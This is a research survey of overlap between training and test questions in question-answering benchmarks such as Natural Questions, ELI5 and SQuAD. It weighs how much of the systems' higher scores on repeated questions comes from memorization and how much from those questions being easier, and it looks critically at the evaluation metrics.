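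The 2.1% and 32.5% figures measure different things. The 2.1% is a share of all 51,713 test questions, of which only 3,610, about 7%, come from Natural Questions, and Qian and colleagues do not break their count down by benchmark. If 32.5% of those 3,610 are repeats, that is about 1,170 questions, more than they count across all the benchmarks. Their threshold also misses obvious repeats. For example, "who does the voice of nala in the lion king" and "who played nala in the lion king movie" share 6 of 11 distinct words, a similarity of 0.55. The low figure is therefore no reason to think that search agents' Natural Questions scores are free of repeats.

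The results from Qian and colleagues hint that search agents gain less from repeats than BART did. They trained an agent on automatically generated questions, only 25 of which resemble a test question and share its answer. Search-R1 was trained on the benchmark's own questions. When both use the same 7-billion-parameter language model, Qian and colleagues' agent scores 39.7 on Natural Questions and Search-R1 scores 39.3. With a smaller model, the scores are 38.0 and 34.1. If Search-R1 were recalling many training answers, it would probably score higher than the other agent. But the agents differ in other ways, and the language model they share may have been trained on these questions before either team began its own training.

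In *Beyond Reasoning*, a closed-book study, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) dealt with repeats more directly, by removing them from the test set. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on 10,000 randomly chosen questions from Natural Questions. Before testing, they used a program to list the training questions most similar to each test question, and a large language model to judge whether any of them asked for the same fact. They removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions, or 8.6%.

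That rate agrees well with the 2020 count, although a machine produced it six years later using a different method. A repeated question has 2.8 near-duplicates on average in the full training set of about 79,000. A random sample of 10,000 training questions would include at least one of those 2.8 about 31% of the time, so we would expect up to 10% of the test set to be repeated in that sample.

On the 3,300 questions that remained, reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 30.2% to 46.4%, with a language model judging the answers. Two other models gained 13 and 14 points. Ordinary training on questions with their answers, which is how Lewis and colleagues trained BART, changed the three models' scores by between −0.7 and +2.6 points. Closed-book systems can therefore improve on questions they have not trained on, but how much they improve depends heavily on the training method.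 Yang and colleagues scored only the questions that passed their filter, so their results give U for these models but not R.

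## Why unseen questions are harder: new combinations and new names

Systems may score higher on repeated questions because they remember them, but those questions may also be easier. Lewis and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that common answers are probably rarer among no-overlap questions. Their scores cannot show how much of the gap comes from memory (R − R₀) and how much from difficulty (R₀ − U).

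### A search program that never saw the training questions

Some search programs need no training, so their results can show how hard the questions are without help from memory. One of these, BM25, is a refinement of TF-IDF that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2020) compared it with the search component of DPR, which was trained on Natural Questions. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one of the top 100 passages contained the answer.

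| Search program | Repeated | New question, known answer | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (untrained) | 81.2 | 85.1 | 70.6 |
| DPR (trained) | 93.2 | 89.5 | 76.8 |

BM25 scores about four points lower on repeated questions than on new questions with a known answer, although with some 300 questions in each group that could be chance. It scores 10.6 points lower on no-overlap questions than on repeated ones. DPR's gap between those two groups is 16.4 points, so BM25, which has no memory of the training questions, has a gap about two-thirds as large.

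DPR beats BM25 by 12 points on repeated questions but by only 4 to 6 points on the other two groups, and some of that extra gain probably comes from memorization. Mao and colleagues attribute the larger gap to BM25's inability to recognize paraphrases. But BM25 compares questions with passages, not with other questions, so this weakness should hurt it in all three groups.

*Learning to Retrieve Passages without Supervision* (2021) extends the comparison to TriviaQA, using the top 20 passages. BM25 finds the answer for 76.4% of all TriviaQA test questions and 56.0% of the no-overlap ones. DPR drops only slightly more, from 79.7% to 56.4%. On Natural Questions, BM25 drops by 7.4 points and DPR by 11.4.

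These figures probably exaggerate how hard the no-overlap questions are. A passage counts as a success if the answer appears anywhere in it, and an answer like "India" appears by chance far more often than "1,020 – 1,080 kg". Even so, the objection has some force against comparisons with no-overlap questions, though much less against comparisons with new questions that have a known answer.

### Breaking a question into parts

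Liu and colleagues sorted new questions by what was new about them. Their program first divides each question into four kinds of parts: the question word, the verb, any entities with a Wikipedia article, and any remaining details. "Who is the owner of Reading Football Club?" becomes "who", "is", "Reading Football Club" and "owner".

S(q) is the set of parts of a test question q, and C is the set of parts that occur in at least one training question. These two sets define the following classes.

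- Overlap: a single training question q′ contains all the parts of q, so S(q) ⊆ S(q′).
- New combination: every part of q occurs somewhere in training, but no single training question contains them all. So S(q) ⊆ C, but S(q) ⊈ S(q′) for every training question q′.
- New entity: q names at least one Wikipedia entity e that no training question names, so e ∈ S(q) but e ∉ C.

"What is the most popular religion in Sweden?" is a new combination. The training set includes the same question about Ukraine, and other training questions mention Sweden. A question about the first female detective at the Pinkerton Detective Agency contains a new entity because no training question mentions the agency.

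A set of parts doesn't show how the parts fit together, so a question about when England beat France has the same set as one about when France beat England. The program also makes mistakes in finding entities, so the annotators checked its sorting. For each new combination, they looked at the training questions that shared the most words with it and rejected it if one of them was the same question in different words. They rejected a question about the corporate tax rate in Great Britain, for example, because the training set has one about the rate of corporation tax in the UK. For each new entity, they checked that it was a real Wikipedia entity and that the training questions did not contain it under a slightly different name.

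In Natural Questions, 1,105 questions were classed as new combinations, 597 as having a new entity, and 837 as repeats. The annotators left out questions with details that training did not cover, such as "fourth movie" where the training questions had only "movie", so the classes omit some questions that are new in other ways.

### Scores on the three classes

The scores below are exact-match percentages on Natural Questions. RePAQ is the program that looks for a matching question in a bank of 65 million.

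| System | Overlap | New combination | New entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| RAG | 75.8 | 30.4 | 37.7 |
| DPR | 71.3 | 25.9 | 33.8 |
| RePAQ | 78.6 | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| T5-11B | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

Every system does far worse on both kinds of new question. The three systems that read documents (FiD, RAG and DPR) score seven or eight points lower on new combinations than on new entities, while T5-11B and BART score lower on new entities. The standard error is about 2.5 points for FiD's 7.7-point difference and about 1.8 points for T5-11B's 4.9-point difference, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

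The pattern is less regular on the other benchmarks. FiD again does better with new entities on TriviaQA (66.2 against 58.1), but RAG shows no difference there, and neither RAG nor DPR shows a clear difference on WebQuestions. Liu and colleagues point out that the WebQuestions training set is so small that even well-known names can be missing from it, so a "new" entity there is often not obscure.

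### Why documents help more with new names

An open-book system can search for a name that wasn't in its training data, and an unusual name leads it to the right pages. For example, one test question asks who played the detective in *Little Boy Blue*, a television drama. The system can answer from the retrieved passage alone, which names the series and says that Stephen Graham was cast as a detective.

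For the new combinations that Liu and colleagues inspected, the retriever often found no such passage. None of the passages retrieved for "Who played Mary in Christmas with the Kranks?" mentions both Mary and the film. FiD answered Julie Gonzalo, whose passage lists the film among her roles. The expected answer was Felicity Huffman, but her passage doesn't mention Mary either, so the passages gave FiD no basis for choosing between the two.

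A closed-book system needs to have stored facts about the entity in a question. If tens of thousands of training questions never mention that entity, the general text the model trained on may contain little about it either. Liu and colleagues find that T5-11B then often gives the answer to a superficially similar training question. Of its answers to new combinations, 63.2% also occur as training answers, as do 53.3% of its answers to questions with a new entity. These percentages are weak evidence on their own because, by the 2020 count, about 46% of new questions in Natural Questions have an answer that also occurs in training. Even a perfect system would therefore give training answers to nearly half of them.

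Liu and colleagues conclude that open-book systems struggle to combine familiar parts. This cannot fully explain the scores because, as they note, a question with a new name is also a new combination. A system whose only weakness was combining parts would do no better on questions with new names than on new combinations of familiar parts. The two classes in Natural Questions also differ in their subjects and in how clearly people phrased the questions, so artificial datasets built to test how well systems combine parts give cleaner evidence. *CompoST* (2025) cites an experiment by Keysers and colleagues in which language models did well on familiar kinds of combination and much worse on structurally new ones.

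### Testing other explanations

#### Worse search results

Poor retrieval explains part of the gap between repeated and new questions. DPR's top 20 passages contain the answer for 89.5% of repeated questions, 74.7% of new combinations and 75.4% of questions with a new entity. The last two figures are so close that retrieval, at least by this measure, cannot explain why FiD does better on new entities than on new combinations.

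FiD reads 100 passages per question, and these contain the answer for 92.0% of repeated questions and 82.4% of new combinations. If FiD is right only when its passages contain the answer, then when they do, it correctly answers about 49% of new combinations (40.0 / 82.4), compared with 86% of repeated questions. At the same 49% rate, raising retrieval on new combinations to 92.0% would lift FiD's score on them to about 45, closing 5 of the 39 points between the two groups.

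Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had a language model write a likely answer, sentence and page title for each question and added these to the search terms. Combining the resulting search results with DPR's own, and using a similar reading component, raised the score from 34.6 to 38.1 on new questions with a known answer and from 19.3 to 23.9 on no-overlap questions. The better search results didn't help on repeated questions, where the score fell from 69.4 to 66.7.

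Liu and colleagues also changed the passages that FiD reads, giving it one that contained the answer and 99 random ones. FiD then scored 74.3 on repeated questions, 46.1 on new combinations and 54.0 on new entities. The gap between repeated questions and new combinations shrank from 39 points to 28, so missing or distracting passages seem to cause over a quarter of the original gap.

#### Common wrong answers

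Liu and colleagues tested whether FiD picks whichever plausible answer its passages mention most often. They took 544 questions on which FiD's wrong answer appeared more often in the passages than the right one, and masked enough mentions to make the two equally frequent. FiD then answered only 44 of the questions correctly.

#### Unfamiliar forms of question

Two questions can have the same form but different subjects, as in "who plays X in Y". Liu and colleagues counted how often each form occurs in training and found that FiD is more accurate on common forms. They estimate that its overall score would rise by about 11 points if it handled every form equally well. But common and rare forms are spread similarly across the three classes, so familiarity with forms does not explain why accuracy is so much higher on repeated questions.

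#### Unpopular subjects

Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on new combinations falls as the number of training questions that mention the same entity rises. Many of the most frequent entities are countries, and a search for one returns plenty of relevant passages with plausible wrong answers. For example, when asked how many farmers there are in the USA, FiD answered 2.2 million, which is the number of farms, instead of the expected 3.2 million.

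Some questions about frequent entities also have several defensible answers. Asked for the average salary of a US congressman, FiD gave the 2008 figure and was marked wrong because the reference answer is the 2012 figure. Half of the development questions that name the US are ambiguous, according to annotations that Liu and colleagues took from earlier work.

This is the most direct evidence against the idea that popularity makes questions easy, but Liu and colleagues ran this analysis, and the one on question forms, only on questions for which the search had found a passage with the answer. The search may well find answers about popular subjects more easily, and this selection would hide that advantage. The result is also limited to open-book systems. A closed-book system has no distracting passages to read and may well do better on popular subjects.

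#### Unfamiliar names

Liu and colleagues tested whether new names interfere with FiD's reading of the passages. They took 100 questions with a new entity and replaced its name, in both the question and the passages, with one from the training set. FiD's answer stayed the same in 73 cases. Some of the 27 changes came from faulty replacements or a different level of detail, such as "624 CE" in place of "13 March 624 CE". Three of the changes turned a wrong answer into a right one. An unfamiliar name is apparently a minor obstacle once FiD has its passages. The test does not show whether new names are harder to search for, because the passages stayed the same apart from the name.

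### How much of the gap is left for memory

Memorization probably explains most of the gap for BART. BART correctly answers 76.3% of the repeats in the stricter count but only 67.6% of those in the 2020 count, which allowed looser rewordings. How closely a test question matches a training question should make little difference to a system that has not memorized the training questions.

BART's correct answers on WebQuestions also come almost entirely from the training answers. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) reports that 604 appear there and 5 do not. Those 5 consist of words from training answers and from the questions. Of all BART's answers, correct or not, 88.5% were training answers, compared with 59.3% of the reference answers.

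The best evidence comes from *PAQ*, which trained BART in two stages and scored it on the same questions after each. The first stage used the bank of generated questions together with the Natural Questions training set, and the second used only the Natural Questions set.

| BART | Repeated | New question, known answer | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the final round | 52.8 | 24.4 | 9.4 |
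| After the final round | 69.8 | 22.2 | 7.5 |

The final round added 17 points on repeated questions and nothing on the others. The questions did not change, so their difficulty cannot explain the gain. If the model had only learned to phrase answers the way the annotators do, its scores on new questions should have improved too. Memory probably contributes more than 17 points in total, because the model had already seen the training questions once before the final round.

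FiD is harder to judge. When Liu and colleagues gave it only random passages, it answered just 5.1% of repeated questions correctly, so it does not reproduce stored answers as BART does. But FiD had trained with relevant passages, never with random ones alone. Given good passages, it could still use its memory of a training question to choose among the candidate answers. That would be consistent with the 28-point gap that remained when it had one passage containing the answer.

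If R₀ equals the score on new questions with a known answer, as assumed earlier, memory accounts for about three-quarters of R − U for FiD and over nine-tenths for BART. BM25 does about equally well on those questions and on repeated ones, which partly supports the assumption. The figure for FiD is still probably too high, because better search results account for part of its advantage and only some of that improvement comes from training on near-duplicates.

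### The missing control

The studies of these groups lack a simple control. They don't report how a model that has never trained on the benchmark's training questions scores on the same groups of test questions. If such a model did equally well on repeated and new questions, difficulty probably wouldn't explain the gap in trained systems. If it scored 20 points higher on the repeated ones, a good part of the gap would not come from memory.

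Researchers have tested suitable models but do not appear to have published their scores by group. For example, *Generate rather than Retrieve* (2022) tested InstructGPT, a language model with 175 billion parameters, without giving it any documents or training it on the benchmarks. The model scored 20.9 on Natural Questions, 57.5 on TriviaQA and 18.6 on WebQuestions. Both teams that sorted the test questions released their labels, so anyone who kept the model's answers could work out its scores by group. Those scores would still need to be interpreted with some caution, because the web text that InstructGPT trained on may have included the benchmark questions.

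The closest published result for answers comes from reading comprehension. *Complex Reading Comprehension Through Question Decomposition* (2022) grouped test questions by how many of their short word sequences also occur in the training questions. As the overlap increased, a BART model trained on those questions did better, while GPT-3, which was given only a few examples in its prompt, did worse. So on that benchmark, questions that resemble training questions do not seem inherently easier. But counting shared word sequences is a much looser test of similarity than looking for near-duplicates, and the two models differ in far more than their training questions.

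Retraining a system without the near-duplicates would be a stronger control and would remove little data. Annotators found 325 repeated questions in Natural Questions, with an average of 2.8 near-duplicates each. That is about 900 training questions, or little more than 1% of the training set.

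## Long answers: two counts of the same kind of overlap, 81% and 23%

Annotators found repeats in about a third or fewer of the test questions in the three short-answer benchmarks. They could use the stored answers as a check, because two questions could count as the same only if their answers matched. Paragraph-length answers can't be checked this way, because two people who explain the same thing will write different paragraphs. The count then depends on what the raters take "the same question" to mean. Two teams studied questions from the same Reddit forum, and one reported that 81% of them had a paraphrase in the training set, while the other reported 23%.

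### ELI5 and its filter

The questions come from Explain Like I'm Five, a forum where people ask for explanations in simple language. Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) collected about 272,000 of them for *ELI5*, keeping only questions and answers that other users had voted up. One is "How do jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems?" Questions average 42 words, because many people add a paragraph of clarification, and answers average 131.

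Fan and colleagues tried to prevent systems from doing well by memorizing similar questions. They compared the wording of every pair of questions using TF-IDF, then drew the validation set (also called a development set) and the test set only from questions without a close neighbour.

This was more careful than removing exact copies, but a filter that compares words still misses the same question asked in different words. "How do electronics keep memory after you take all power sources away?" shares few words with a question about how solid-state devices retain information without power. If the comparison included the clarifying paragraphs, it could also have missed identical questions because the users went on to write different things.

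### Random documents, equally good answers

An experiment with a different purpose led to the suspicion that many repeats had remained. Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *KILT*, had combined ELI5 and ten other datasets into one benchmark with a public leaderboard. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that ranked first for ELI5 on that leaderboard. The system finds seven relevant paragraphs in Wikipedia and writes an answer with those paragraphs as input.

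To see how much the paragraphs helped, Krishna and colleagues replaced them with random ones from Wikipedia. The system's score on ROUGE-L, the benchmark's measure of answer quality, fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. When people compared the two sets of answers, they preferred the ones written with relevant paragraphs 40% of the time and the ones written with random paragraphs 33% of the time, and otherwise called it a tie. With a second version of the system, which chose its words more freely, people slightly preferred the answers written with random paragraphs, by 37% to 31%.

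The system's answers didn't depend on its documents, yet they seemed to contain relevant knowledge. Its answer to a question about protecting electronics from solar flares mentioned Faraday cages even when it was given random paragraphs. The general text used in its initial training consisted of books published before 1919, so ELI5's own training questions were a likely source of this knowledge.

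Krishna and colleagues also mention another possible reason for the result. Reddit users don't write their answers from the Wikipedia paragraphs that the search program finds, so the model may have learned in training that the paragraphs are of little use. Repeating the experiment only on questions without a paraphrase in the training set would help to separate the two explanations. The original experiment was a good reason to look for repeated questions, but it can't show how many there are.

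### The first count

Krishna and colleagues took 300 questions from KILT's ELI5 validation set and used their own search program to find the seven most similar training questions for each. Three crowdworkers rated every pair on a three-point scale:

- 0: not a paraphrase
- 1: a similar topic, but a different question
- 2: approximately the same question

Krishna and colleagues used the majority rating, then checked the ratings by hand. For 81% of the validation questions, at least one of the seven training questions got a 2. Every validation question had at least one training question on a similar topic.

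They present 81% as a minimum because there may be paraphrases outside the top seven. As with the short-answer counts, this holds only if the accepted pairs are real paraphrases, and here the raters agreed much less. Kappa was 0.29 (Fleiss' version, which handles more than two raters), compared with 0.85 for the annotators of the short-answer benchmarks. Of all pairs, 39.5% ended up with a 2, 47.8% with a 1 and 12.7% with a 0. If individual workers used the ratings in about those proportions, two of them would agree by chance on 40% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.29 means they actually agreed on about 57%.

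Rating errors can also inflate the count, because a question counts as repeated if even one of its seven pairs is rated a paraphrase. If the final ratings wrongly accepted 10% of the pairs that are not paraphrases, a question with no real repeat would have a 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52% chance of being counted as repeated. Majority voting and the check by hand should have kept the error rate well below 10%, but even at 2% the chance would be about 13%.

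An automatic count was much lower. Krishna and colleagues used a language model trained to recognize duplicate questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website. It flagged 43.6% of the full validation set of 1,507 questions and 46% of the 300 questions that people had rated. They noticed that the classifier often missed valid paraphrases with very different wording, which explains part of the difference. Lenient crowdworkers could explain some of it too. In *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks*, Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues (2021) compared ELI5 questions by their embeddings and also found substantial overlap, but judged it to be much smaller than 81%.

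KILT's version of ELI5 may also contain more repeats than the original. Petroni and colleagues had annotators check 3,000 validation questions and kept the 1,507 for which they found supporting evidence in Wikipedia. Subjects that Wikipedia covers well are probably also ones that many people ask about. KILT's training set also has 272,634 questions, about 35,000 more than Fan and colleagues describe. If the extra questions did not go through the TF-IDF filter, they could account for some of the repeats.

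### The recount

Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) built *CREPE*, a dataset from the same forum, to study questions that rest on a false assumption. One example is "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", since power plants don't store current. About a quarter of the questions they annotated have this problem. They doubted the 81% figure and recounted using a four-point scale. They took 104 validation questions and used Krishna and colleagues' search program to find the seven closest training questions for each.

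| Rating | Relation between the two questions | Share of validation questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different meaning and different intention | 45.2% |
| 2 | Similar intention, but a different literal meaning or different assumptions | 31.7% |
| 3 | Mostly the same meaning, but it takes background knowledge to see this | 6.7% |
| 4 | Straightforward paraphrase | 16.3% |

Yu and colleagues count only ratings 3 and 4 as paraphrases, which gives 24 of the 104 questions, or 23.1%. The small sample gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is far too little to explain a difference of 58 points.

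A pair of questions about blood transfusions shows how the two scales can give different results. The validation question asks how the body integrates donated blood, especially when the donor's red blood cells carry different DNA. The training question asks how a transfusion changes the DNA in blood. Yu and colleagues give this pair a 2, which doesn't count as a paraphrase, because only the validation question assumes that the transfused red cells carry DNA. A crowdworker using the three-point scale could easily have called them approximately the same question.

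Which rating is better depends on what the system has to do. Yu and colleagues want it to detect false assumptions, and mature human red blood cells have no DNA, so the difference between the two questions is essential to that task. The difference matters less for a system that has to write an explanation, because a good answer to either question would say what happens to the donor's DNA, and training on one would probably help with the other.

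But the definition of a paraphrase can't account for the whole gap. Even if we count every rating of 2 as a repeat, which is about as generous as one can be, the recount rises only to 54.8%, 26 points short of 81%. Either Yu and colleagues were stricter in both designing and applying their scale, or they looked at different questions.

### Which questions did they sample?

Yu and colleagues write only that they sampled "the validation set", by which they probably mean the development set of CREPE, their own dataset. They label the validation questions in their examples "Dev", as they do CREPE's development set elsewhere. They also say they tried to filter out paraphrases automatically, could not find a good threshold, and so kept all the questions, which only makes sense if they mean the dataset they were building. However, they introduce the recount as a second look at a claim about the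 original ELI5, which suggests that they used ELI5's data.

If that is right, both counts could be roughly accurate for their own data, and the 23% is no reason to doubt the 81%. CREPE's training questions date from 2011 to 2018 and its development questions from the first half of 2019. Splitting by date probably lowers the overlap, because people who ask about the same piece of news tend to do so within a few weeks, so their questions end up on the same side of the split. Yu and colleagues also required more upvotes than Fan and colleagues did, and their annotators removed subjective questions. The classifier's 46% and the poor agreement between raters would still be reasons to doubt the 81%.

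If Yu and colleagues did sample ELI5's validation set, the two teams judged similar pairs and reached very different conclusions, so neither percentage means much without its definition of overlap. Re-rating Krishna and colleagues' 300 questions on the four-point scale would show how much of the gap is due to the raters.

In the version of *CREPE* published the following year, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue again that their dataset has little overlap. A program that finds the closest training question and copies its label (false assumption or not) scores 54.1 on the test set, against 47.8 for random guessing. But only 3,462 of CREPE's training questions have labels to copy, so the result is very weak evidence about repeats among the other 196,385.

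They also defend some repetition because people on the web do ask similar questions, so a system should be free to answer by finding a similar old question. The same defense can be made for ordinary short-answer scores.

Researchers still use ELI5, sometimes in smaller samples. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, a paper from June 2025, uses 10,444 ELI5 questions for training and 1,056 for testing. By Krishna and colleagues' ratings, a repeated test question has about 3.4 paraphrases among its seven closest training questions. If the new sample was random and those ratings hold for it, roughly one test question in ten would have a paraphrase in the smaller training set.

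### Copying answers from similar questions

If most validation questions are repeats, a program should be able to do well by copying answers. Krishna and colleagues tried this and scored the copied answers with ROUGE-L.

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both the system's answer and a reference answer, even if other words come between them, and computes F1 from the length of that series. Take the reference "jellyfish have a simple net of nerves" and the answer "jellyfish have nerves". All three words of the answer occur in order in the seven-word reference, so the score is 2 × 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.60. The answer "jellyfish have no nerves" gets 2 × 3 / (4 + 7) ≈ 0.55, although it contradicts the reference. In KILT, ELI5 questions have about 12 reference answers on average, and an answer's score is its highest against any of them.

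The table gives validation set scores multiplied by 100. RAG and DPR are the retrieval systems from the short-answer comparison. Here, DPR supplies passages to BART.

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| Random training answer | 16.2 |
| BART with DPR | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest answer to the closest training question | 20.7 |
| Longest answer to any of the seven closest | 21.1 |
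| Longest human reference answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| Best human reference answer | 26.2 |
| Best answer to any of the seven closest | 28.5 |

Copying the longest answer from a similar training question scores higher than both retrieval systems. Choosing the best answer from the seven closest questions would score higher than everything else, but this requires knowing the reference answers, so it only gives an upper bound.

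This does not prove that the near-duplicates are valuable, because repeating the question five times also beats both retrieval systems without answering anything. Longer answers tend to get higher ROUGE-L scores, and a question contains many of the words that its answer will use. The hidden test set gives slightly better evidence for copying. There, the score for repeating the question falls to 16.9, below the 17.4 of BART with DPR, while copying the answer to the closest training question still scores 18.7.

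Fan and colleagues had tried copying in 2019 with much less success. Their nearest-neighbour baseline, which compared average word embeddings, scored 12.5, while their best model scored 23.1. The baseline is hard to compare with the copying result from Krishna and colleagues, who had a better search program, deliberately chose long answers and used KILT's version of the data.

### Did the repeats raise the score?

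Repeats added about 14 points to a typical total for the trained short-answer systems. Krishna and colleagues split the 1,507 validation questions by whether the classifier had flagged them as repeats. Their own system scored 24.6 on ROUGE-L for the flagged questions and 24.2 for the rest, a gap of 0.4. With R − U at 0.4 and p at 43.6%, the repeats would add less than 0.2 of a point to the ROUGE-L total. The gap was 0.8 on single-word F1, which ignores word order. On the 300 questions that people had rated, the system scored lower on repeated questions (24.3) than on the others (24.8), although the second group had only 53 questions.

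One explanation is that repetition barely helped this system. Memorizing 131 words for each of 272,000 questions is harder than memorizing short answers like "Bob Geldof". A model with 486 million parameters may have learned the style of ELI5 answers and some general knowledge, which would help about equally with repeated and new questions.

The other explanation is that ROUGE-L cannot detect the effect, and the evidence for this is strong. A random training answer scores 16.2 and the best human answer 26.2, so only ten points separate an irrelevant answer from an excellent one. ROUGE-L can also rank answers in the wrong order. The system scores 24.4 and the longest human reference answer 21.2, but people comparing the two chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%.

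A system that recited the longest answer to the closest training question would get a ROUGE-L score of 20.7, nearly four points less than Krishna and colleagues' system gets by writing its own. Reciting a memorized answer to a repeated question earns full credit when answers are short, but here it would probably lower the score. We should therefore expect a gap close to zero even from a system that had memorized a great deal.

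The classifier's errors also make the comparison less clear. It left 54 of every 100 questions unflagged, and if the human ratings are right, at least 35 of those 54 also have a paraphrase in the training set. Most of the supposedly new questions would then be repeats. Correcting for this would roughly triple the ROUGE-L gap, to a little over one point, which is still small.

The search did work better for flagged questions. For 17.0% of them, the top Wikipedia page was one that annotators had marked as relevant, compared with 10.4% of the others. The search program had trained on ELI5's questions and answers, so it may have benefited from the repeats, or the repeated questions may concern subjects that are easier to find pages about. The better pages could hardly have improved the answers, because the system wrote equally well from random pages.

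Human judgments of the answers, reported separately for repeated and new questions, would be more informative than ROUGE-L, but they would be slow to collect and not very reliable. Krishna and colleagues' volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, needed about two minutes for each pair of answers and often didn't know the subject well enough to tell which was correct.

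## Reading comprehension: performance on unseen pairs of question and passage

In reading comprehension, the passage usually contains the answer, so a system doesn't need to have memorized it. Repeated questions should therefore matter less than in open-domain question answering. But a model can still score well without understanding the passage, either by recalling a similar training question or by following crude clues in the text.

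Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, tested models on questions and passages from datasets they had not trained on, and scores fell by about 40%. This drop reflects how poorly the models transferred between datasets, so it is not the counterpart of the drop that Lewis and colleagues found on unseen questions.

### Five models on five test sets

Sen and Saffari used the 110-million-parameter version of BERT, an early language model. They trained a separate copy on each of five datasets and scored every copy on all five test sets. Two of the datasets are Natural Questions and TriviaQA, here with a Wikipedia text for each question. SQuAD 2.0 is the original SQuAD plus about 50,000 questions that cannot be answered from the passage. In QuAC, one crowdworker questions another about a Wikipedia article. For NewsQA, people wrote questions about CNN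 articles after seeing only a headline and a summary.

The researchers converted all the datasets to the format of SQuAD 2.0, in which a model either copies a stretch of the passage or marks the question as unanswerable. Most of the official test sets are private, so they tested the models on the development sets. The table gives F1 scores, with bold marking each model's score on the dataset it was trained on.

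| Trained on | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | **75.6** | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | **58.7** | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | **73.5** | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | **33.3** | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | **60.1** |

The average is about 60 on the home dataset and 35 elsewhere (a calculation from the table, not a figure in the paper).

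The model trained on QuAC scores higher on SQuAD (39.4) and Natural Questions (33.8) than on QuAC itself (33.3), an exception to Sen and Saffari's statement that all models do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. QuAC is a hard test, partly because its questions belong to a conversation and Sen and Saffari left out the earlier turns. An earlier BERT model that used the conversation scored 54.4.

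Comparing models within a column avoids this problem, because the test questions stay the same and only the training data change. The home model scores highest in every column. Its lead over the average of the other four ranges from 13 points on QuAC to 38 on NewsQA. Each test set also counts equally in the two overall averages, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the 25-point gap between them.

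### Why the drop says little about repeated questions

Sen and Saffari did not search for near-duplicates between training and test sets. When they tested a model on the same dataset it was trained on, the score therefore covers a mix of near-duplicate and new questions in unknown proportions.

The Natural Questions test set probably contains a substantial proportion of repeats. Its 3,368 questions come from the same original development set that Lee and colleagues filtered to make the open-domain test set, where between a quarter and a third of the questions are repeats. If 32.5% of the questions here were also repeats, and the model trained on Natural Questions answered all of them perfectly, it would still have to average about 61 on the other questions to reach its overall score of 73.5. The four models trained on other datasets average 42 on the whole test set, so repeats are unlikely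 to account for all of its advantage over them.

SQuAD should have fewer repeats because it keeps all questions about one article in the same set. But in *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023) found a near-duplicate pair split between its training and development sets. The development question asks which cells were responsible for immune response under Elie Metchnikoff's cellular theory, and the training question asks for the same cells in other words. Both questions have the same answer, "phagocytes", and the same passage, presumably because two Wikipedia articles share it. Hartill and colleagues also found identical questions in the training and evaluation sets of BoolQ, RACE and other standard datasets. They print only the most similar pair for each dataset, so their examples do not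 show how common such pairs are.

Scores on datasets a model was not trained on have a different problem, because the question-passage pairs are new in style as well as content. Answers average 14 words in QuAC and 3 in SQuAD. If a model trained on SQuAD picks exactly the right 3 words from a 14-word reference answer, its F1 is only 2 × 3 / (3 + 14) ≈ 0.35. No model trained on another dataset scores above 22 on QuAC, and the difference in answer length may explain some of that failure.

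F1 can depend heavily on the style of an answer. In a later experiment, *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) tested one language model on SQuAD with the passage in its prompt. The model's F1 was 71.1 when it was told what form the answer should take and 22.6 when it was not. Recall was higher without the instruction, at 93.9 against 89.6, so the model was still finding the right words but surrounding them with others.

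In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) separated the effects of new content and new style much better. They built their test sets the same way as the original SQuAD, with nearly identical instructions and pay for crowdworkers, and changed only the source of the passages. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each test set themselves. The table gives F1 scores for a larger version of BERT and for these human readers.

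| Source of the passages | BERT-Large | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 92.7 | 95.1 |
| New Wikipedia articles | 90.8 | 92.4 |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.8 | 92.1 |

BERT's score fell about 2 points on new Wikipedia articles. Human scores fell slightly more, so the new questions may just be a little harder. On product reviews, BERT's score fell 12 points and human scores only 3. Switching to an unfamiliar source therefore lowered BERT's score much more than new content from a familiar one. SQuAD's original test articles were also absent from training, so these results don't compare repeated questions with unseen ones. But they do suggest that much of the drop in Sen and Saffari's grid comes from differences between the datasets and not from new content alone.

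Miller and colleagues similarly criticize Sen and Saffari's study and several others because the datasets differ all at once in how people collected the questions, where the passages came from and who wrote the answers. Even human scores differ by 10 points between the original SQuAD and NewsQA.

### Words shared by the question and the passage

Sen and Saffari do discuss "overlap", but they mean question-context overlap:

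overlap = question words that also occur in the passage / all question words.

The measure compares a question only with its own passage, so the overlap can be anywhere from 0 to 1 both for entirely new questions and for questions that appear word for word in the training data.

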